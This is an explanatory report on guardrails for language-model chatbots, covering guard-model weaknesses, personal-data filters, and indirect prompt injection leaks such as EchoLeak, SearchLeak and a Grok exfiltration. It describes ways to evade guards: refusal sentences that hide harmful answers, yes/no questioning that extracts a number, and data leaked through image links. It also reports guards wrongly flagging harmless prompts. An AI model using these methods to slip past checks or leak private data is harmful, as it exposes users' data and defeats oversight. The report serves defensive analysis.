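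Detectors often misjudge text because of the language it is written in. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard only on English and did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. Meta's smaller Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million parameters, takes 19 milliseconds per check, compared with 92 for the larger version, but its underlying model had no multilingual training. Meta reports that the smaller version's AUC falls from 0.995 in English to 0.942 on the multilingual test, where the larger version scores 0.995. A company that chose the smaller version for a multilingual chatbot would lose some protection in other languages, and its English tests might not reveal the loss.

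A detector may also accept less text than the main model. Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* accepts 128,000. A high limit doesn't guarantee that a guard is accurate on long inputs. If the software cuts a document to fit the detector's limit but passes the whole document to the main model, the text past the limit goes unchecked. A text-only guard also cannot check images.

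Meta advises developers to split long inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. This covers the whole text, but an instruction divided between two segments may look harmless in each. Each extra segment also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 1 per cent per segment and the errors are independent, a document of 10,000 tokens, which needs 20 segments, has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, chance of at least one false alarm. Segments of the same document resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be well above 1 per cent.

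### Reliance on surface cues

Even a detector that reads the whole text correctly may have learned misleading shortcuts from its training examples. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains how this happens in agents trained to resist attacks. Attack examples very often contain certain trigger words, and few harmless examples do, so a model can reduce its training errors by recognising those words without learning to assess the request. A text's position and subject can also become shortcuts, because injected instructions often come last and security tasks appear mostly in attack examples. Detectors learn from similar data, so the same explanation plausibly applies to them.

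A detector that relies on certain words can miss attacks that avoid them and flag harmless messages that contain them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that deleting attack-associated words from harmless prompts, with everything else unchanged, sharply reduced how often prompt guards refused those prompts, so the words themselves must have caused many of the refusals.

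*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often guard models wrongly flag prompts from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three trigger words. Granite flagged 1.77 per cent of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54 per cent and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.65 per cent. The reported counts imply about 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's increase was from two prompts to twelve. The exact percentages are therefore rough, but the rate rose for several guards. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts, but so would a guard that never flags anything, so this result is good only if they also catch attacks.

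Changing the threshold may not help when a detector makes opposite errors on different material. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, studied a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in production. It caught only 43 per cent of harmful requests in a test on gambling, but it blocked 67 per cent of harmless requests in a test on role-play. A lower threshold would have caught more of the gambling requests but also blocked even more harmless role-play.

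### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one shortcut from the training data to the components inside guard models. They tested nine guard models from six families. These models check answers, so an output rail would use them, and five also report whether an answer is a refusal.

The researchers first examined two training datasets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". These labels may be correct, since most refusals are harmless. But the guards had almost no examples of answers that refuse and then supply harmful content anyway, so they could learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety.

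Feng and colleagues inserted a stock refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the harmful content unchanged. They counted the answers that a guard had correctly flagged before the change but passed with at least one of three such sentences. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, made this error on 37.7 per cent of 282 harmful answers when the refusal sentence came at the beginning. With three unrelated sentences, the rate was only 0.7 per cent, so the extra text alone was not the cause. In many of the errors, the guard's harm label changed but its separate refusal label did not.

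Two guards built with the Aegis2 dataset had error rates of about 5 per cent, close to their rates with unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe answers in more varied forms, so this result supports the explanation based on training data, though the guards also differed in other ways. Smaller versions of the same guard were generally more vulnerable.

The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining. Using 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict, they searched each guard for the attention heads and neurons, small processing units in the network, that contributed to the error. They permanently switched off 0.7 to 8.6 per cent of these units in seven guards, leaving out the two Aegis2 guards, which had little to repair. The table shows the share of harmful answers in the WildGuardTest dataset that each guard stopped flagging when a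 refusal sentence came first. Numbers after the guards' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 11.70% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 8.51% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 0.00% |
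| Average | 16.39% | 3.44% |

On a second dataset, Aegis2 Test, the average fell from 20.35 to 4.14 per cent. The repair also worked in most cases when the refusal sentence came later in the answer, although the researchers had searched only with sentences at the beginning.

Feng and colleagues report that normal performance stayed broadly the same. On unaltered answers in WildGuardTest, the guards caught an average of 76.7 per cent of the harmful answers, up from 71.6 per cent. But calculations from the published scores show that precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, fell for all seven guards. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, it fell from about 70 to about 56 per cent. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the guards more likely to flag any answer as harmful. The method also requires access to a guard's internal components, so a developer who rents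 a closed service cannot use it.

### The policy and the untrusted text in one prompt

Like the model it protects, a guard model can be attacked through prompt injection, because its policy and the conversation it has to judge arrive in a single stream of text. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard, as a language model, may be susceptible to prompt injection that alters or bypasses its intended use. An encoder such as Prompt Guard does not have this weakness because it takes no written instructions and can only produce scores for its labels, although misleading cues can still affect those scores.

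OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to give the system prompt priority over a user's message. In one test, the user's message tried to make the model write a phrase that the system prompt forbade. OpenAI reports that both models passed less often than the general models they were made from. The larger passed 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for its original, and the smaller 51.2 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent. The larger model was better than its original at keeping the system prompt secret, scoring 99.3 per cent against 83.2 per cent.

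These tests measured the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI does not recommend, so they don't measure how often hostile text would change a classification. They do show that training a model to apply policies doesn't automatically make it better at resisting conflicting instructions. The model's written reasoning is also not a reliable safeguard. According to OpenAI, it can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the developer's policy.

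### Repairs and what they cost

Text normalisation converts a message to a standard form before the detector reads it, so that superficial differences have less effect. Meta made a related change in Prompt Guard 2, whose tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, resists attempts to exploit how it divides words. Meta gives no separate result for this change, so its contribution is unclear, but checking time did not increase. Normalisation can only undo changes that its designers anticipated, and it may erase distinctions that matter, such as accents that separate one word from another. If the main model still receives the original message, it and the detector can still read the message differently.

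Broader training has clearer results. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on a larger collection of examples, including artificial attacks and material from attempts to break earlier versions. It also changed the training objective to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text, and it credits this change for the rise in detection from 21.2 to 97.5 per cent. The detector takes no longer to run than before, so the extra work falls on whoever collects the data and trains it. Meta still warns that attackers may design attacks to evade the detector, and recommends fine-tuning it on prompts from the application it will protect.

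Sangfor updates its guard model as new threats appear in customers' traffic. Ming and colleagues report that the system needs a description of the threat and at least 30 examples, which language models use to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Further checks remove bad examples and keep those that are difficult for the current guard, along with some easier ones to preserve what it already does well. The system then trains a new guard on all the accumulated data, and Sangfor deploys it if it does well enough on the new threat without getting too much worse on older ones.

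A standard update takes about 16 hours, and one that needs an extra training stage takes about 24. Only about two of those hours are human work, whereas Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours in total. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over for the other, an attack in a language for which the models could not generate good enough training data.

The updates greatly improved detection of the threats they targeted. For territorial misinformation, the guard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, rose from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. The final version scored slightly higher than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and slightly lower on the sixth. But each update uses eight high-end processors for about six hours, and Sangfor's rules allow a new version to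 lose up to five points on an earlier threat. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, though they have published their test sets.

The system can update the guard only after somebody has recognised a threat. Part of it looks for groups of messages that differ in meaning from the training data, but people still decide whether a group is harmful. Ming and colleagues kept this human check to make it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training data. The published update times start when staff begin confirming a threat, so they exclude the time when the old guard lets it through unnoticed.

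## Checks on answers that may contain private data

A rail for personal data usually runs several kinds of detector on the same answer. Patterns find items with a regular format, such as email addresses. Named-entity recognition uses a language-processing model to find items with no fixed format, such as names and places. Some rails also use a guard model to judge whole sentences. If the rail finds personal data, it can block the answer or alter the part that contains it.

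### One answer through Presidio

Suppose a company's personnel chatbot writes this answer: "Daniel Ortiz works in Leeds. His Social Security number is 219-09-9999 and his email address is d.ortiz@example.com." Before the user sees it, NeMo Guardrails can pass it to Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding and removing personal data. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes the tool as a set of recognizers, each looking for one or more types of data.

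Presidio runs a language-processing model that splits the answer into words and should mark "Daniel Ortiz" as a person and "Leeds" as a location. Other recognizers search for patterns that match email addresses and Social Security numbers. A pattern recognizer can also validate its matches. For a card number, it tests the digits with a checksum formula that every genuine number satisfies and most random numbers fail.

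For each item of personal data it detects, Presidio reports the type, the start and end positions, and a score. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on filtering personal data out of automated payments, describes these scores as heuristic weights, not probabilities. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean 85 per cent of such detections are correct. Nearby words can raise a score, although the standard version compares only single words, not phrases. NeMo Guardrails has a default score threshold of 0.2, which NVIDIA tells developers to raise if they want fewer false positives.

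A second module then alters the text. By default, Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* replaces each item with its type, so the answer would begin "PERSON works in LOCATION". The developer can instead delete an item, encrypt it, or cover some of its characters with a symbol. Covering only some characters can leave a lot exposed. Microsoft's sample request hides the last four digits of a nine-digit telephone number, which leaves 10,000 possibilities. Masking also depends on finding the whole item. In another of Microsoft's examples, the tool detects only a first name and leaves the surname in the text.

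Blocking the whole answer avoids these leftovers, but it also removes the harmless parts. Red Hat's starter configuration blocks any user message in which Presidio finds a person's name, including "My name is John Smith". That may suit a service that should never handle names, but it would make most customer-service chatbots unusable.

Another option is to replace private data with realistic false data. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that does this before a user's query goes to an outside model, then restores the originals in the reply. In 1,124 test queries, none of the known personal data reached the model unaltered. This protects users from the company that runs the model. It would not protect Ortiz from a stranger using the personnel chatbot, because restoring the originals would give the stranger his real number. Leaving the false number in place would protect him, but the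 stranger might think it was real.

### An order number that looks like an identity number

A shop's chatbot might also tell a customer, "Your order number is 219099999." The nine digits are the same, so they can't show which number is private. Zoho's *US Social Security Number*, the documentation for a similar detector, confirms that Social Security numbers have no checksum to test.

A detector can still apply a few format rules. taoq-ai's *United States Detectors* rejects a US Social Security number if its first three digits are 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, if the middle two are 00, or if the last four are 0000. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999, or 888,931,098, acceptable numbers, about 89 per cent of all nine-digit numbers. The rules would therefore do little to stop the detector from mistaking a shop's nine-digit order numbers for Social Security numbers. Canada's social insurance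 number also has nine digits, but AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* notes that it has a check digit, a test that only one random number in ten would pass.

US Social Security numbers were easier to validate before 25 June 2011, when the government began assigning them at random. According to PRIA, an association for the US property-records industry, the first three digits had depended on the state, and the government published the highest middle digits it had issued for each three-digit prefix. A detector could use those lists to reject combinations the government had not yet issued. The lists now help only with numbers issued before the change.

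The surrounding text gives better evidence. Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)*, a rule for its data-loss prevention service, requires a keyword within 300 characters of the digits, and Zoho uses the same distance. Requiring a keyword would normally clear the order number, but not if the shop's message also included "We will never ask for your social security number." It can also make a rail miss a real number. If someone asks the personnel chatbot for Ortiz's number and it replies with the digits alone, the keyword is in the question, and a rail that reads only the answer won't find it.

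### What current tools find

Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of personal items that a tool finds, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are personal.

Presidio's accuracy varies greatly with the type of data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for email addresses in two datasets, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for locations. *SurrogateShield* found that about half of Presidio's detections of birth dates were wrong, because its recognizer flags dates of every kind. On transcripts of mathematics tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a recall of 0.747 and a precision of 0.254, which means that roughly three in four of the items Presidio flagged were not personal data. Many were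 ordinary numbers in the lesson.

Language models handle varied wording better than simpler tools but can miss items those tools find. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared Presidio, spaCy's named-entity recognition and a Qwen language model on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. Qwen had the best overall score on both, but its recall fell from 0.917 on familiar text to 0.787 on unfamiliar text. In the unfamiliar text, it missed 22.3 per cent of people's names, while spaCy missed 4.9 per cent. Presidio found every Social Security number in both sets. These results support combining the tools, with pattern matching for numbers and a model for less regular data.

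In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. They tried five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records. The table gives two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. One counts any overlap with the right item as a success, while the other requires the exact start and end. The last column covers the most sensitive data, such as religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

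| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall on most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The difference between the two F1 scores matters for masking. OpenAI's filter often found the right area of text but not exactly where the private item began and ended, so a mask based on its output might leave part of it visible or cover harmless words beside it. The test also included incomplete items, such as initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Presidio found 2 per cent of these, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

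Presidio scored low partly because the test covered 51 types, and Presidio found almost nothing for many of them. Also, language models generated the records, which may have made them easier for other language models to read.

High recall is of little use if a tool flags too many harmless conversations. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore compares detectors' recall with each one set to flag only 0.1 per cent of harmless chats in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The paper's own detector came first in 11 of 14 comparisons under the paper's definitions of personal data and in 9 of 14 under the original labels, so a detector's score depends partly on which definitions the test uses.

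### What the providers warn about

Microsoft does not guarantee that its *Presidio* software will find all sensitive information, and it tells developers to use other protections as well.

AWS lists more specific gaps in the filter for Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models. The filter checks ordinary text going to and from the model, but it doesn't check the data in tool calls or the results that tools return. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. If a developer has turned on logging, the log contains the original request, even if the filter masked it for the model. AWS also warns that detection works less well on single words and short phrases.

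Google's Cloud DLP service combines built-in detectors with dictionaries and patterns that customers define. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) uses Cloud DLP and Presidio as baselines for finding sensitive columns in tables, and reports that both treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive. Nearby words can help Presidio recognize a telephone number, but don't show whether it belongs to a private person or a company's switchboard. Neither tool can determine from the text alone whether the person asking has a right to the information.

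### Information without the words

Microsoft defines the items that Presidio looks for as spans of text that can directly identify someone. But an answer can reveal a private fact without containing any such span. It could describe a number in words, compare it with another number, or confirm a guess. In 2023, testers using a fake employee table got past each version of their guardrail by changing the form of the answer.

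Giving the guard model the user's question helps it interpret answers such as "yes". Red Hat's sample prompt for checking answers includes both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, but only from the current exchange. If the user established earlier that "it" meant Ortiz's number, the guard model may receive only a harmless-looking question and a one-word answer.

Computer security has a stricter standard, non-interference, under which nothing the user can observe depends on the secret. Let *s* be Ortiz's number and *x* everything else that affects the system, including all the user's messages. If *O*(*s*, *x*) is everything the user sees, non-interference requires

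*O*(*s*₁, *x*) = *O*(*s*₂, *x*)

for every *x* and every pair of possible numbers *s*₁ and *s*₂. In other words, someone could change Ortiz's number in the database and no user would notice any difference. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so for them the requirement is that changing the number leaves the probability of every possible output the same.

A rail that approves answers one at a time cannot establish this. It checks only the answer the system gave with the real number, not the one the system would have given with a different number. Suppose a user asks whether the number is even. "Yes" and "no" are both acceptable text, so the rail approves either, and the user learns something about the number. The rail's decisions can also leak information. If it looks up the real number and blocks only answers that contain it, a block confirms that the number in the answer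 was right.

Thirty yes-or-no answers can identify a nine-digit number, even though none of them contains any of its digits. There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, so identifying one takes log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, which it does when it rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Ten such answers reduce a billion possibilities to about a million, twenty reduce them to about a thousand, and thirty are enough to leave only one, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

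The format rules for Social Security numbers barely reduce the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find one, because the 889 million numbers they allow still take 30 questions. But someone who already has the last four digits needs only 17 questions to find the other five.

The calculation assumes that every answer is correct, but language models make mistakes. If each answer had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all thirty would be right only about 21 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 80 per cent, but would take 90 questions. The improvement could be smaller, because a model may well repeat the same mistake when asked again. The calculation shows what the answers could reveal in principle, but a real chatbot might refuse to answer or make too many mistakes for the method to work.

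### Tracking sessions, limiting queries and fixing the format

A rail could look for this pattern by reading the whole conversation. Thirty questions about the size of one employee's number would look suspicious even if each answer seemed harmless. But the user could mix them with ordinary questions or spread them over several conversations and accounts. A personnel officer might also have good reason to ask many questions about one employee, so a rail that flags such questions readily would interrupt legitimate work.

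Counting look-ups is more reliable than judging the purpose of a conversation. The application's code can count how many times it gives Ortiz's record to the model, whoever is asking, and stop after a set number. If the limit is ten yes-or-no answers in total, there are only 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and someone who then guesses the number has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The limit has to be permanent because Ortiz's number doesn't change, and a limit of ten answers a day would allow all thirty in three days. However, anyone could use up a permanent limit and stop Ortiz from asking about his own record.

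Query limits work only if each answer is short and has a fixed format. A paragraph with 30 places where the model can choose between two words has more than a billion versions, so in principle a single reply could reveal an entire nine-digit number. If the application instead accepts only *m* possible answers, including refusals, *k* answers can reveal at most *k* × log₂(*m*) bits. If the user can get "yes", "no" or a refusal, and all three can depend on the number, 19 questions are enough to reveal it.

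A fixed reply format can still leak private data if the model chooses the values that go into it. Suppose the chatbot may reply only with a leave balance from 0 to 30 days. Someone who manipulates the model into encoding the Social Security number in those 31 values can get the whole number in seven replies. The application can prevent this by having ordinary code read the balance from its own field and insert it in the reply. Then neither the model nor the secret affects the figure.

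### Checking records before the model reads them

A retrieval rail can remove the number from Ortiz's record before the record reaches the model. If the rail replaces every number with the same label, the model receives the same text whatever his number is. Non-interference then holds for his number, however many questions people ask, as long as the number can't reach the user some other way.

The detector's task is also easier at this stage because the number appears in the record as the company stored it, whereas the user can influence how it appears in an answer. Red Hat's service has a separate endpoint, an address to which an application can send retrieved records and tool results for checking. Amazon's filter doesn't check tool results, so a developer using it has to check them separately before passing them to the model.

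This protection fails wherever the detector misses a number. A detector with 97 per cent recall would miss about 300 numbers in a set of 10,000 records with one number each. If the number is always in a labelled field, ordinary code can remove the field without detecting anything. Free text is harder, because the same number might be in an old email or a scanned form. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found 2,342 US Social Security numbers in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document-sorting software.

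The text that replaces a private item must not reveal information about the original. Presidio can replace an item with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from it. A plain hash is poor protection for a nine-digit number, because a computer can calculate the hashes of all one billion possible numbers and look for a match.

Removing data this early also limits what the chatbot can do. It could no longer tell Ortiz which number the company has on file for him, even after he proved his identity. The application would need to fetch the number through a separate route that checks his permissions.

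### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. A check on the finished answer therefore runs after the user has already read most of it.

NeMo Guardrails checks a streamed answer in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens, and each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. Any item of up to 51 tokens will fit entirely within at least one check, which is more than enough for an identity number.

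However, a chunk may contain a number without the words that identify it. If the answer mentions Ortiz's Social Security number at token 100 and gives the digits at token 210, the second check includes the digits but not the words that explain them. A detector that relies on nearby keywords could then miss the number. NVIDIA's suggested settings for faster streaming, 50-token chunks with a 20-token overlap, make this more likely.

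When a developer turns on streaming with output rails, the default is to send each chunk to the user before checking it. If the rail then finds Ortiz's number, it stops the stream and returns an error, but the user's device has already received the number, even if the application deletes it from the screen.

Developers can change this setting so that the rail checks each chunk before sending it. The user then waits for the model to write the first 200 tokens and for the rail to check them. Smaller chunks shorten the wait but require more checks and give each one less context. Even with this setting, the rail can't take back a chunk that becomes sensitive only when combined with a later one. The rail might approve a passage that names Ortiz and then block the next one because it describes his illness. The user would still have his name and might guess from the interruption that something private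 came next.

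## Leaks from deployed assistants that read outside content

In the 2023 employee test, the testers tried to get other people's data out of a chatbot by asking it questions. A developer can reduce that danger by limiting what each user may look up. But when an assistant reads email or web pages, a stranger can take data from the assistant's own user by planting instructions in that material, which is called indirect prompt injection.

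Several familiar checks do little to prevent these leaks, because they can all decide correctly while a user's mail goes to a stranger. Suppose Daniel Ortiz has an office assistant that can search his mailbox. He is allowed to read everything in it, so a rail that checks his permissions correctly approves every search. The input rail passes his question because it is harmless. An output rail may find personal data in the answer, but the data comes from his own mail, and an assistant that hid it from him would be useless.

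Non-interference is still the right standard, but the observer is now the stranger rather than the user. Ortiz's mail stays private if everything that reaches the stranger would be the same whatever the mailbox contained, even if the assistant has followed the stranger's instructions. The assistant could still do other harm, such as giving Ortiz a false answer.

### Private data, outside content and a way out

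This kind of leak requires an assistant that can access private data, read content from strangers and send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), he applied the term to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and said similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

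How the data gets out is the easiest part of a leak to overlook, because an assistant can leak data without any tool for sending messages. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the browser requests it from the address in the assistant's answer. That address can contain private text, which whoever runs the server receives with the request. A link has the same effect if the user clicks it.

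Limiting the number of questions would do very little to prevent these leaks, because a single web request can carry a lot of data. A user who could get only yes-or-no answers needed thirty of them to identify a nine-digit number. A six-digit login code takes log₂(10⁶), or about 20 bits, which fit into four characters from a 64-character alphabet. A web address can be hundreds of characters long, so it has room for the code and much of the email that contained it.

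Different rails should stop each part of the leak:

| Part of the leak | Rail that should stop it | What the rail has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Execution rails on look-ups, and retrieval rails that mask records | Which data the task needs, since the user has permission to see all of it |
| Outside content | Retrieval rails and checks on tool results that look for injected instructions | Whether ordinary-looking text contains instructions for the model |
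| A way out | Output rails on links and images, and execution rails on tool calls | Every form a link can take, and every place an address can lead |

Blocking any one part prevents the leak, but removing a part usually removes a feature too. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, for example, loses features because it restricts the assistant's outside connections. Most products keep all three parts and rely on checks between them.

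Web browsers can block the same route for leaks by enforcing a content security policy, a list of addresses from which a page may load images and other material. This policy isn't a rail, because the browser enforces it without checking the conversation.

### EchoLeak

To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves relevant material from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider's email could make Copilot send private data to the outsider's server. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its researcher Itay Ravia described it in a report with the same title as Willison's note.

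According to Ravia (2025), anything in the text the model was reading was at risk, including the chat history, the material Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the company. Emails in the mailbox were exposed only if Copilot had retrieved them. However, the attacker did not need to know what the text contained, because the model could pick out whatever seemed most sensitive.

The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. It worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the hostile email to answer it. Ravia reports that this happened for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

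The attack got past four protections. The first was a detector for indirect prompt injection, meant to keep hostile instructions from reaching the model. It relied on such instructions looking different from normal correspondence, but Ravia acknowledges that the email could easily pass for instructions to the employee who received it. Business email is full of requests, so a detector strict enough to catch this email might also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

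Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but the filter's fixed rules missed some forms of link that the chat window accepted. The filter and the chat window parsed the same text differently, as some detectors and the models they protect do.

The browser's content security policy should then have blocked any request to an unapproved address, but some of Microsoft's own services were approved and would pass data on to unapproved addresses. The last protection was Copilot's practice of naming the sources it used. This might have alerted the user to a strange email, but an attacker could write the email so that Copilot left it out.

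Several checks in a row can be weaker than their individual miss rates suggest, because attacks do not necessarily arrive at random. If three checks each missed 10 per cent of attacks, and their errors were independent, only one random attack in 1,000 would get past all of them. But a researcher can work on one check until something passes, keep that part, and move on to the next. Ravia describes this kind of progress, with early versions that needed the victim's help and a final one that did not.

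Two of the failed protections ran fixed code, which had seemed the safer choice for catching the phone plan that did not exist. In that case, though, the company had a complete list of its own plans. The developers of a link filter need a complete list of the ways to write a link, and whoever writes a browser policy needs to know what every approved service does with a request.

Ravia proposes a more specific name for the underlying failure, "LLM scope violation", which means that untrusted input makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is useful because it puts more weight on an instruction's source than on its wording. It is harder to apply, since the model does not strictly separate instructions from data. Aim Labs, which had a product to sell, said it had developed a guardrail against such violations, but Ravia gives no test results for it.

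According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### SearchLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, reported another leak from Copilot, through the search page of its business version. It lists emails, login codes, meeting details and company files among the data at risk. The attacker's instructions could start a new search, so they could reach anything the victim had permission to see and Copilot could find, whereas EchoLeak could only reach data in the text the model was already reading.

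The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address and would have looked safe to most people and many email filters. The search page treated text in the link as a request from the user, even though it came from whoever had written the link. Varonis had already found this weakness in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the business version.

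Microsoft had anticipated that an answer might contain web-page code, so its output check turned such code into plain text, which a browser displays without acting on it. But the check made the answer safe only once it was complete. Copilot streamed the answer to the browser, which acted on the code as it arrived, so the private data had already gone by the time the check took effect. Varonis does not report that the check failed to recognise anything.

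This means that a check's miss rate gives only part of its failure rate in use. Let *m* be the miss rate and *p* the probability that the check finishes before the text takes effect. If the two are independent, the share of harmful answers that do their damage is

1 − *p*(1 − *m*).

A check that misses 1 per cent of harmful answers but finishes in time only half the time lets 50.5 per cent through, while one that misses 10 per cent but always finishes in time lets through only 10 per cent. In SearchLeak, *p* was close to zero, so better detection would have made almost no difference. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because it gives the detector a finished text and records the label but not how long it took.

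NeMo Guardrails' default streaming mode also checks text only after sending it, so an unauthorised person could read the answer. In SearchLeak, the user was entitled to read the answer, and the harm came instead from a request the browser made automatically.

Varonis recommends making the text safe when the browser displays it. This check should take little time, because software can turn code into plain text piece by piece without interpreting what it means.

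As in EchoLeak, the browser's list of approved addresses failed because it included a Microsoft service that would contact an outside server on request. This suggests that Microsoft's 2025 repair closed the routes Aim Labs had found but left other services of the same kind on the list.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its account. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and customers need to do nothing, but it does not say what it changed. According to Varonis, the attack needed every one of the weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. If Microsoft fixed only one, an attacker might still be able to combine the others with a new flaw.

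### How serious the two flaws were

Both flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and have severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10. The table gives the scores from Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), along with assessments from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot | Click a link |
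| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| NVD's score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Could an attacker automate it? (CISA) | Yes | No |
| Technical impact (CISA) | Total | Partial |
| Known exploitation (CISA) | None | None |

The vulnerability database GCVE lists the component ratings for EchoLeak in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft took into account that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and might let an attacker alter some data. NVD counted neither, so its score is lower. Ravia claimed a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, but both Microsoft and NVD rated the flaw mainly as a loss of confidentiality.

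Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that Microsoft lowered SearchLeak's severity score because the victim had to click, while NVD decided that no user action was necessary. Changing that one answer in the standard formula moves the score from 6.5 to 7.5. Varonis's account supports Microsoft's view that the victim had to act.

A score of 6.5 counts as medium, but Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "Critical" on its own scale. Expert Insights attributes that label to Varonis, although it appears in Microsoft's advisory. The scores estimate what an attack could do and don't measure the number of victims.

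### The Grok report

In August 2026, the security firm Adversa AI reported in *Zero-click Grok data theft* that a hostile web page could make Grok, xAI's assistant, send a user's chat and personal details to an outsider.

There appears to be no public report of a fix, though xAI could have made one without announcing it. Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. xAI had acknowledged the first report but had not answered two further messages. The Russian magazine Xakep, in *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), reported that there was still no patch or temporary protection at the end of August.

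### Demonstrations and known theft

All three leaks were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports identifies a real victim. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions another team that had made Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox earlier the same week. These tests show that the products could leak data, but they give little idea of how often an attack would succeed, since neither Ravia nor Varonis published a success rate. The companies that found the three leaks also sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

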